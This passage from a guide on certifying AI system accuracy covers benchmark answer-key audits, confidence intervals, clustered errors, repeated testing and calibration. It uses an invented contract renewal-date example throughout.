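| UGPhysics | 22 failures | 18 / 3 / 1 | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
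| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 questions | 30 / – / 2 | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70 questions | 21 / – / 5 | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

In the first four benchmarks, only 12 of the 250 failures were model errors. Many of the grader errors came from programs that compare formulas by their form. PHYBench's program gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had the same quantity written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

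The CritPt figures need more care because the official solutions are not public and the experts reviewed only 56 of the 70 questions. They worked out their own solutions to those 56, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against them before anyone had repaired a question. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from the marking, though some could come from the change in question set.

### What happens when experts review only failures

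On HLE-Physics, the physics part of a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose by 31 points, although it answered no more questions correctly. The score went from 47.3% of 202 questions, or about 96 correct answers, to 78.7% of 116, or about 91. It rose because 86 questions were dropped, all of which the model had failed.

Dropping those questions was reasonable if they were flawed. But of the 116 that remain, only the 12 failures were reviewed. Nobody reviewed the 104 passes, and some of them may be on flawed questions too. A model can pass a flawed question by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, or by guessing an assumption that the question left out. Each such pass adds one to both the number correct and the total, which pushes the score above the model's accuracy on sound questions.

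Flawed questions often produced passes on CMT-Benchmark. Before the repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol passed 122 of its 200 attempts. Only 20 of the 50 questions were sound, and at four attempts each they account for at most 80 passes, so at least 42 passes came from flawed questions.

On HLE-Physics, the effect is probably a few percentage points. If a quarter of the 104 unreviewed passes were on flawed questions, and the model did as well on those as on the other passes, its accuracy on the sound questions would be about 76% instead of 78.7%.

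Reviewers' mistakes can also raise the score. If a reviewer wrongly calls a hard question flawed, a real failure is dropped from the score, but no pass can be dropped this way because nobody reviews the passes. Two people reviewed 84 of the 98 HLE-Physics failures and disagreed in 13 cases about whether the benchmark or the model was at fault. A third reviewer settled these. Even if all 13 were sound questions that the model got wrong, its score would be at least about 71%.

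The reviewers also saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which may have swayed them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports a similar weakness in its own checks, because the labelling form showed the grader's verdict.

Ansari and colleagues point out that the model often solved a dropped question correctly and lost the mark only because the key was wrong. Correcting the key would have given the model credit for those answers, so dropping the questions could have left its score lower than a full repair of the benchmark would have. Auditing only failures overstates accuracy on the sound questions, but by too little to explain a rise of 31 points. The score on CMT-Benchmark, where experts reviewed everything, rose by 26 points.

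A few points can still decide a comparison between providers. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 were nearly level on HLE-Physics before the audit, at 47.3% and 47.0%, and scored 78.7% and 75.7% after it. But only GPT-5.6-Sol's failures prompted a review, so a flawed question that it passed and Fable 5 failed still counts against Fable 5. This could account for some or all of the 3-point gap.

Medical regulators dealt with this problem long ago. When a laboratory compares a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one, it has to recheck at least some of the patients on whom the tests agree, because the tests may both be wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says in its guidance that it knows of no scientifically valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by rechecking only the disagreements.

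### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. In each one, a model has to fix a problem in a real piece of software, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. In 2024, three experts reviewed each task before it went into the benchmark. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

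In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a detail that the task description omits. One task's tests fail any program without a function called `get_annotation`, though a correct fix doesn't need that name. In 18.8%, the tests check for features beyond those described. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Flaws like these can raise the scores of contaminated models, since a model exposed to the original fix may meet requirements that the task doesn't state.

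The 59.4% applies only to those 138 difficult tasks. That is 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and the audit gives no rate for the other 362. The rate there is probably lower, because tasks that models fail are more likely to be faulty. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on 50,000 images from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark whose labels people have since rechecked. About 11% of the images had a wrong label, but among the 1,892 that all 66 image classifiers got wrong, 61% did.

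After that audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Software agents then investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their verdicts 249 were broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. This time the percentages refer to the whole public set, but nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the true share could be higher.

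By then the best reported pass rate on the benchmark was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. If 249 were broken, as the engineers counted, the minimum is 105. Weak tests may explain some of these passes. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

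### Defects that pull in different directions

In the physics and coding audits, most of the defects found had lowered scores. The document benchmark RVL-CDIP shows why a certifier can't assume that defects lower scores. It has 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, which a model has to sort into 16 types, such as letters, invoices and résumés. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports that seven annotators spent about two years going through every page. It found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong and that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. Most pages also carry an identification code stamped on them during the litigation, and a program that uses only these codes can sort the pages with 69% accuracy.

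The highest published score is 98.8%, which a model can reach only by repeating most of the wrong labels. Here the models had trained on pages with the same kinds of labelling error, so they learned to make the same mistakes as the key. The physics models mostly solved the problems themselves and usually lost marks when the key was wrong.

Larson and Leach retrained 13 models and fixed the defects one at a time. For BERT, a model that reads the text of the page, correcting the labels raised accuracy by 3.3 points, removing the codes lowered it by 0.9, and removing duplicated pages from the test lowered it by 3.0. These changes add up to a loss of 0.6 points, but making all three together raised accuracy by 1.1. For all 13 models, the combined result was 1.2 to 1.8 points higher than the sum of the separate changes.

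Most of the discrepancy comes from an overlap between two of the defects. Pages without a duplicate in the training set are more likely to have a wrong label (13.1%, against 9.4% for pages with one). Removing the duplicated pages therefore raises the share of wrong labels in the test, which causes some of the apparent drop in models' accuracy. With corrected labels, accuracy drops less when the duplicates are removed. A certifier who finds several defects should fix them all and score the outputs again, because adjusting the old score for each defect separately can give a total adjustment that is wrong, even in its sign.

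### Auditing the renewal-date test

The firm's certifier should write down the rules for the audit before anyone sees a score. The rules need to cover, for example, what counts as the renewal date when a contract rolls over every month, and when to repair or drop a faulty question. RVL-CDIP came with no definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write their own before they could call any label wrong. Even then, the line between letters and memos stayed unclear, and that ambiguity accounts for much of the 31% error rate they report for letters.

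The grading program is easy to test. The certifier feeds it correct dates in several formats, along with wrong dates, blanks and answers that contain two dates, and checks that the program marks each one as the rules require.

Then two lawyers who did not work on the key read a random sample of the contracts that the system passed, as well as those it failed. Each writes down a date before seeing the key or the system's answer, and without knowing whether the system passed. If they disagree, a more senior lawyer decides. Disagreement may well be common, since pairs of reviewers in the physics audit gave different verdicts on 29% of the failures they both examined. If the senior lawyer can't settle the date either, the certifier drops the contract for every provider and reports how many contracts it dropped.

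According to the key, the system got 120 of the 160 amended contracts right, a score of 75%. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the lawyers check all 40 failures and a random 60 of the passes, and find that 8 of the rejected dates were correct and 3 of the accepted dates were wrong. That suggests about 6 wrong dates among all 120 passes. Correcting only the failures would raise the score to 128 out of 160, or 80%. Correcting the passes as well would give an estimated 122 out of 160, or 76%. Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the real number among the 120 could easily be a dozen. The certifier can remove that doubt by having the lawyers read the other 60 passes.

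For a large test, checking a sample is usually the only practical option, and the result can be close to that of a full review. In an earlier study, Larson and colleagues checked 16,000 of RVL-CDIP's training pages and estimated that 8.1% of the labels were wrong. The full review, counting errors in the same way, found 9.0%. Software that looks for suspicious labels found fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones because it relied on models trained on the same faulty labels.

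The certifier can regrade the outputs it already has if the audit changes only the key or the grading program. Xiao and Cai note that if the audit changes a question, say by adding a missing schedule to a contract, the system has to answer it again.

The certificate should then give both scores, 75% as first marked and 76% after the audit, along with how many passes and failures the lawyers checked and what they changed. Ganhotra (*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026) asks for a similar audit trail with every published benchmark score, and criticises OpenAI for announcing that tasks in both coding benchmarks were broken without releasing its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, nobody else can recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks. The firm's contracts are private, so its certifier can't publish the corrected dates, but it can show each provider the verdicts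 on its own outputs and let the provider challenge them.

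## Computing the score and deciding whether it passes

Suppose a certifier asks an AI system 200 questions, drawn at random from the cases that matter to the buyer, and the system gets 184 right. (The contract figures in this section are invented.) The score is 92% and the buyer requires 90%, but the system has not yet earned a certificate, because a worse system could have scored as well by luck. Even with a perfect answer key and grader, a system that is right only 89% of the time would get 184 or more in about one of every ten such tests.

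### From a score to an interval

To allow for luck, the certifier reports a 95% confidence interval around the score. If it drew new sets of questions again and again and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the system's true accuracy. For a score $\hat p$ on $n$ independent questions, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

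where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 184 correct out of 200, it runs from 87.4% to 95.0%.

A buyer with a minimum standard only needs protection against accuracy that is too low. The certifier can therefore put the whole 5% risk at the lower end, by setting $z$ to 1.645 and using the minus sign. This gives a one-sided lower bound of 88.3%, which is below the 90% minimum, so the system doesn't pass. It would have needed at least 187 correct answers.

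The result also doesn't show that the system falls short of 90%, since its accuracy could well be 93%. The verdict is "undecided", and certifiers should expect to reach it often. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Epstein decided before running any model that the best one would pass if its whole interval lay above the threshold and fail if the whole interval lay below it. Otherwise, the test would need more questions. GPT-6 Astra Pro got 127 of 137 questions right, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. That result is undecided at both the original 90% threshold and the 95% threshold Epstein later set. If the score stayed the same, a test of about 350 questions would put the whole interval below 95%.

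Errors in the answer key can change the result when it is this close. If two of the 127 answers marked correct were actually wrong, the interval would fall entirely below 95%, and the model would fail.

### Small tests and perfect scores

A simpler interval starts from the standard error, which measures how much a score typically varies from one random set of questions to another:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

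The interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for AI tests. The method works because averages over many independent questions follow a bell curve (the central limit theorem).

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many AI tests are too small to rely on the central limit theorem. They picked 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The method also fails when every answer is right, because the standard error is then zero. A score of 20 out of 20 would give an interval containing only 100%.

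Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian calculation starts with every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely, then updates on the results. After 184 right and 16 wrong answers, the accuracy follows a Beta(185, 17) distribution, and its middle 95% is almost identical to the Wilson interval.

They also advise against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing questions from the test. Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against it too for tests of fewer than 100 items. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds the basic bootstrap especially unreliable at high accuracies, where most certificates' thresholds would fall.

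With 200 questions, the choice of method matters less. The normal interval runs from 88.2% to 95.8%, with each endpoint less than one percentage point from Wilson's, and the pass/fail decision is the same. But the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, so a certifier has little reason to risk using the normal one.

Misreading published error bars is a bigger danger at this size. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that AI companies' charts usually show one standard error on each side of the score, which gives only about 68% confidence. For 184 out of 200, such a bar would run from 90.1% to 93.9%, entirely above the buyer's 90% line, although the test does not support the conclusion that the true score is above that line.

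### How many questions to ask

The certifier should choose the number of questions before the test. If the required accuracy is $a_0$ and the system's true accuracy is $a_1$, the number that gives the system an 80% chance of passing is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{a_0(1-a_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)}}{a_1-a_0}\right)^2.$$

For a requirement of 90%, this gives:

| True accuracy | Questions for an 80% chance of passing |
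|---|---|
| 91% | 5,400 |
| 92% | 1,300 |
| 93% | 560 |
| 95% | 180 |

A 200-question test is thus big enough to certify most systems that are right 95% of the time, but a system that is right 92% of the time will usually fail. If lawyers have to establish every answer, a buyer might do better to lower the requirement than to pay for another 1,100 questions.

Certifying very high accuracy requires a long test with few or no mistakes. If a system's accuracy is $a$, the chance that it gets $n$ questions in a row right is $a^n$. To support a claim of 99% accuracy at 95% confidence, the certifier needs $0.99^n$ to be 5% or less, which first happens at $n = 299$. A test that allows one mistake needs 473 questions. A claim of 99.9% accuracy takes 2,995 correct answers in a row. Even a system with a true accuracy of 99.9% has about a one in four chance of failing the 299-question test by making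 at least one mistake.

Buyers choosing between two providers can use fewer questions by giving both the same test. Suppose one provider gets 372 of 400 randomly drawn contracts right and its rival gets 364, a difference of 2 points. If the buyer treats the two scores as unrelated, the margin of error on that difference is about 3.8 points. But both systems probably struggle with the same bad scans, and contracts that both get wrong don't help show which is better. If only the first provider was right on 18 contracts and only the second on 10, a paired comparison reduces the margin to 2.6 points, which is still larger than the difference, so the test doesn't establish which provider is better.

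Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two systems 80% of the time, under plausible assumptions about how closely their scores match. Researchers disagree about which method to use for small paired tests. Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian method, but in Arawjo's simulations its performance worsened beyond about 125 questions, and an older interval by Bonett and Price did better in the worst case.

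### Questions that share a source

All these formulas assume the questions are independent. Suppose the 200 questions come from 50 contracts, with four about each: the renewal date, notice period, term length and liability cap. A bad scan can spoil all four answers, so a fourth question about the same contract adds less information than a question about a new one.

If $m$ is the number of questions per contract and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on the same contract, the variance of the score grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

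$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With four questions per contract and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The 200 questions therefore carry as much information as 200 / 2.5 = 80 independent ones. Using 80 in the Wilson formula widens the interval around 92% to 84.0%–96.2% and lowers the one-sided lower bound from 88.3% to 85.5%.

A certifier who doesn't know the correlation can estimate the effect from the results. If source $c$ supplies $m_c$ of the questions and the system gets $r_c$ of them right, Miller's clustered standard error is

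$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \left(r_c - m_c\,\hat p\right)^2}.$$

Each term compares the number of correct answers for one source with the number expected at the average score, so the total grows when a system tends to get a source's questions all right or all wrong. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each reading passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one, which is equivalent to losing about eight-ninths of the questions. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the ratio was only 1.10.

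Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows that an interval can be far too narrow when it ignores the sources. The test used school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing the names and numbers. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The ordinary intervals stayed about the same width in both cases, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

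Clustered methods need a fair number of clusters because they estimate the variation between sources from the test itself. Qiu also tried resampling whole software repositories, the sources of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With tasks from only two repositories, the resulting 95% intervals contained the target 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. Widening the ordinary interval to match a correlation estimated from other systems' earlier results raised that rate to 94% or 95%.

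### What repeated runs can and cannot do

Running the system several times on each question reduces one source of uncertainty, which is that it may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Miller separates this from the variation between questions:

$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of runs per question. More runs shrink only the second term. More questions shrink both.

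In Miller's example, a system's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, which makes the variance within questions twice as large as the variance between them. Asking each question twice instead of once then cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds. If a system gives the same answer every time, more runs don't reduce the variance at all.

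Treating five runs on 200 questions as a test of 1,000 questions therefore repeats the clustering mistake, with each question as a cluster. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, many trials shared a prompt and a game. Accounting for this made the intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times wider.

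Miller also warns against lowering the temperature just to make answers more consistent, since this can change the accuracy being measured. The firm's renewal-date test uses temperature zero because the provider will run the system at that setting.

### Mixed models

A certifier can get more out of the same data by modelling how hard each question is. Keller and colleagues do this in NIST AI 800-3 with generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, the chance $p_{ij}$ that system $j$ answers question $i$ correctly depends on the system's ability $\theta_j$ and the question's difficulty $b_i$:

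$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j - b_i.$$

The model treats question difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. Once a computer has estimated the curve's shape and each system's ability, it can average over the whole curve to estimate each system's accuracy on questions outside the test.

NIST applied mixed models to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the science benchmark, the mixed models gave similar accuracy estimates to plain averages, but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy.

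The extra precision comes from extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that a question which is hard for one system is equally hard for the others, relative to their ability. That assumption is false if one provider's system is unusually bad at scanned pages. NIST says that the models offer some ways to check their assumptions. The models also need suitable data. With one system and one run per contract, you can't tell a hard contract from an unlucky run.

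Mixed models can also show where a larger testing budget would help. The 22 models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one on reading small tables and the other on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Results varied more between questions on the table task, and more between runs on the logic task. A certifier with money for more testing should therefore lean towards new questions for the table task and repeated runs for the logic task.

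### Combining cheap grades with trusted ones

Lawyers can't check 10,000 outputs, but a program or a language model can grade them all cheaply, with some errors. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine many of these grades with a few trusted ones.

Suppose the cheap grader accepts 90% of 10,000 outputs. Lawyers then check another 200, chosen at random. The grader accepts 91% of these, but the lawyers find that only 85% are correct. The grader is about 6 points too generous, so the estimated accuracy is 90% − 6% = 84%. In symbols,

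$$\hat a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j-y_j),$$

where $f$ is 1 if the grader accepts an output and $y$ is 1 if the lawyers find it correct. The sums cover the $N$ = 10,000 unchecked outputs and the $n$ = 200 checked ones. The 95% interval is

$$\hat a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}.$$

The first term under the root usually dominates, and it depends on how often the grader and the lawyers disagree. If the grader wrongly accepted 16 of the 200 outputs and wrongly rejected 4, the variance $\sigma^2_{f-y}$ is 20/200 − 0.06² = 0.0964, and the interval is 84% plus or minus 4.3 points. The lawyers' 200 verdicts alone would give 85% plus or minus 4.9, so adding the grader's 10,000 grades reduces the margin of error by only about half a point.

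With a worse grader that made 24 wrong acceptances and 12 wrong rejections, the average gap would still be 6 points, but the margin would grow to 5.9 points, wider than if the certifier had ignored the grader. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the grader's grades by an amount calculated from the data. The weight would be close to zero for a useless grader. In the original example it is about 0.68, and the result is 84.3% plus or minus 4.1 points.

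Arawjo suggests using a grader only if the squared correlation between its marks and the trusted ones is at least 0.4. At 0.4, each trusted mark gives about as much precision as one and a half would without the grader. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.31, and the 200 checks give about as much precision as 285 would without the grader.

The error-rate correction from the previous section is less precise on these figures, giving 83% plus or minus 7.6 points, because the grader accepts more than half of the wrong outputs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the correction in large samples.

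The method works only if the 200 checked outputs and the other 10,000 come from the same population and the lawyers pick the 200 at random. If they concentrate on outputs that look doubtful, the 6-point gap won't apply to the rest. The certifier also can't use the same 200 outputs both to tune the grader and to measure its bias. Finally, there must be enough trusted marks for the normal approximation to hold. Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15, which is a bare minimum.

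### Testing until something passes

A 5% risk of certifying an inadequate system applies to a single test. If a provider can retake the test with new questions until its system passes, the risk grows with each attempt. A system with a 5% chance of passing each time has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) studies this problem for "skills", files of instructions that an AI agent reads before a task. Public registries have begun to test whether a skill helps before they list it. In simulations, a useless skill that its author submitted 20 times passed at least once 42.4% of the time. The rate would have been 64% if each independent attempt had the nominal 5% chance of passing, but the test was stricter than that.

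Checking a single test repeatedly and stopping as soon as it passes causes the same problem. When the registry ran an ordinary significance test after every new task and stopped at the first significant result, it admitted 20.0% to 34.5% of useless skills. When it checked a 95% interval after every ten tasks, it admitted 9.7% to 19.9%. The intended rate was 5% in both cases.

For retakes, the certifier can divide the 5% between attempts, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. On a 200-question test with a 90% requirement, the system would need 189 correct answers on the first attempt and 190 on the second, instead of 187. A similar scheme cut the useless skill's chance of passing over 20 submissions from 42.4% to 2.4%. Dividing the 5% works only if the certifier knows about every attempt. Chettupalli and Dingari have the examiner log each exam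 publicly before it starts, so nobody can hide one that went badly.

A certifier who wants to stop early can use a test built as a series of bets. The certifier starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the system is more than 90% accurate. The stake might be multiplied by 1.05 after each right answer and by 0.55 after each wrong one. For a system with exactly 90% accuracy, this is a fair game, because 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the certifier checks, so the certifier can check after every question and pass the system as soon as the stake reaches 20. With a system that is right 97% of the time, this would typically take about 100 questions. With one that is right 92% of the time, the stake would shrink over time under these bets, and even the best-sized bets would need more than a thousand questions.

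Choosing the best of several versions also inflates the result. Suppose a provider submits eight versions, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and each takes its own 200-question test. The best of the eight will score about 93% on average, and the chance that at least one passes is about one in three. The effect is smaller if all eight answer the same questions, because their chance errors partly overlap. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026), on a competition to assess suicide risk from online posts, estimates that picking the best of eight equally good candidates could add up to 0.014 to the winner's apparent gain. Its team also submitted one change whose measured gain seemed statistically reliable, but it lowered their leaderboard score by 0.0261.

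The simplest remedy is to choose the winning version on one set of questions and certify it on another. If there are no questions to spare, the certifier can divide the 5% among the versions. With eight versions, each then needs 191 correct answers out of 200. No formula can correct for changing the requirement after seeing the scores. Epstein raised the threshold from 90% to 95% after the results were in, but disclosed the timing and gave a clinical reason for the change.

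### The verdict on the renewal dates

The firm's renewal-date test used 240 unamended contracts and 160 amended ones, and the weighted score was 93%. The weights change the variance, which is

$$0.9^2\times\frac{0.95\times0.05}{240}+0.1^2\times\frac{0.75\times0.25}{160} \approx 0.000172.$$

A simple random sample of about 378 contracts would have the same variance. With $n$ = 378 and $z$ = 1.645, the Wilson formula gives a lower bound of 90.5%, so the system passes. The audit's correction to the amended contracts hardly changes this figure.

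The pass is narrow, because two more wrong dates among the 240 unamended contracts would have brought the bound below 90%. Clustered errors could also do this. Each question is about a different contract, but one supplier's contracts often share a template, so their errors may be correlated. If the sample contained groups of five contracts on the same template, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the design effect would be 1.8 and the bound would fall to 89.5%. Before signing the certificate, the certifier should group the results by supplier and check whether the errors cluster.

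## What an average score says about one answer

Suppose a certifier tests a system on 400 randomly drawn contracts, and it gets 368 renewal dates right, or 92%. (The contract figures in this section are invented.) The chance that a particular date is right may be higher or lower than 92%, depending on the contract. The system got 307 of the 320 typed contracts right (96%), but only 61 of the 80 scans (76%). A lawyer with a scanned contract therefore faces about a one in four chance of a wrong date, three times the overall error rate of 8%.

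Splitting the scans into straight and crooked ones would change the figure again. If the system always gives the same output for the same contract, its date for that contract is either right or wrong. A percentage attached to that date describes how often the system is right on contracts that look similar, so it depends on what the buyer knows about the contract.

### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

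If the system gives a renewal date that is a month too early, the firm just reviews the contract sooner than it had to. If the date is a month too late, the firm can miss its chance to give notice and have to pay for another term. Suppose an early date costs €100 on average and a late one €10,000, and two systems each score 92%, with 32 errors. The system with 30 early dates and 2 late ones costs the firm €23,000. The one with 2 early and 30 late costs about €300,000.

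Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured harm separately from accuracy. They tested AI agents on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. A language model read the records, flagged broken rules and rated how serious each violation was, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The safety score is

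$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}.$$

This score is still an average, so an agent that commits minor violations on 4% of tasks gets 0.99, the same as one that commits grave violations on 1%. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't obscure rare disasters. For the same reason, a buyer should ask how many errors occurred at each level of severity.

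### Running the same task again

Imagine two systems that each attempt 100 tasks five times and score 80%. The steady one solves the same 80 tasks on every run and never solves the other 20. The erratic one solves every task on four runs out of five. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish such systems with a measure called outcome consistency:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs on which the system solved task $t$. The steady system scores 1 and the erratic one 0.36. A system that fails every task on every run also scores 1, so the measure is useful only next to accuracy.

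The study covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted 26 τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant work such as finding facts on the web, five times each. Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, shows a substantial gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time.

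In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the same team argues that steady failures are easier to manage than erratic ones, because a buyer can identify the tasks that fail and guard against them. That is right for an agent that issues refunds, because it can't issue a refund five times and keep the most common result. For renewal dates, erratic errors may be easier to fix, because the firm can run the system five times and keep the most common date. If the runs are independent and each is right 80% of the time, that date will be right at least 94% of the time.

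Real runs are not independent, though. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 100 trivia questions, then answered each one three more times. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine wrong answers in all three extra runs, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. The counts are small, but they show that agreement between runs doesn't prove an answer right.

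Models also don't always recognize their own successes. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt each of 100 computer tasks 32 times. It succeeded on 42% of its attempts and at least once on 85% of the tasks. But when it had to choose its best attempt at each task, it chose a successful one on only 54% of the tasks. A larger model, GLM-5.2, chose from the same attempts and picked a successful one on 65%.

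### Calibration

A system can attach a confidence to each answer. The number may come from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, from asking the model for a percentage, or from counting how often the same answer recurs over several runs. The confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the dates with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose the 400 contracts give these results:

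| Stated confidence | Contracts | Average confidence | Correct dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 200 | 98% | 198 (99%) |
| 90% to 95% | 100 | 93% | 96 (96%) |
| 80% to 90% | 60 | 85% | 52 (87%) |
| Below 80% | 40 | 65% | 22 (55%) |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bands:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

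where $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$ and $N$ is the total. Here it is 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

Confidence scores can have a low calibration error and still be useless for judging a single answer. If the system gave every date a confidence of 92%, its calibration error would be zero, but the firm would learn nothing beyond the average. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained one model whose calibration error on mathematics problems was only 0.023, but whose confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

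To detect this, a certifier also measures how well the confidence ranks answers. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The model with the low calibration error had an AUROC of 0.508. The contracts in the table give about 0.86, counting ties within a band as half. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it reflects both calibration and ranking.

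Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but ranking on GAIA had not. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out the failures, although a modest ability to do so would be easy to miss with only 26 tasks.

A model's reported confidence also depends on its training and on how it is asked. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the training that turns a base model into an assistant makes its calibration worse. The model is less overconfident if its answer is presented as the user's before it is asked how likely the answer is to be right. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the confidence question but kept the answers fixed, 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% confidence threshold. A certificate that relies on confidence should therefore specify the exact question.

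Errors in the answer key are especially harmful here because a confident, correct answer that the key marks wrong looks like overconfidence. When Meyer and colleagues reviewed all the apparent errors, DeepSeek's measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91%, and its calibration looked much better.

### Letting the system decline

The firm can use the system's confidence to decide which dates its lawyers should check. In selective answering, the system answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise declines. The certifier uses contracts with known dates to set the threshold, measuring how many the system would answer at each candidate threshold and how many of those answers would be wrong. The last column gives a one-sided 95% bound from the Wilson formula.

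| Threshold | Share answered | Errors among answers | The true error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 3.0% |
| 90% | 75% | 6 of 300 (2.0%) | 3.8% |
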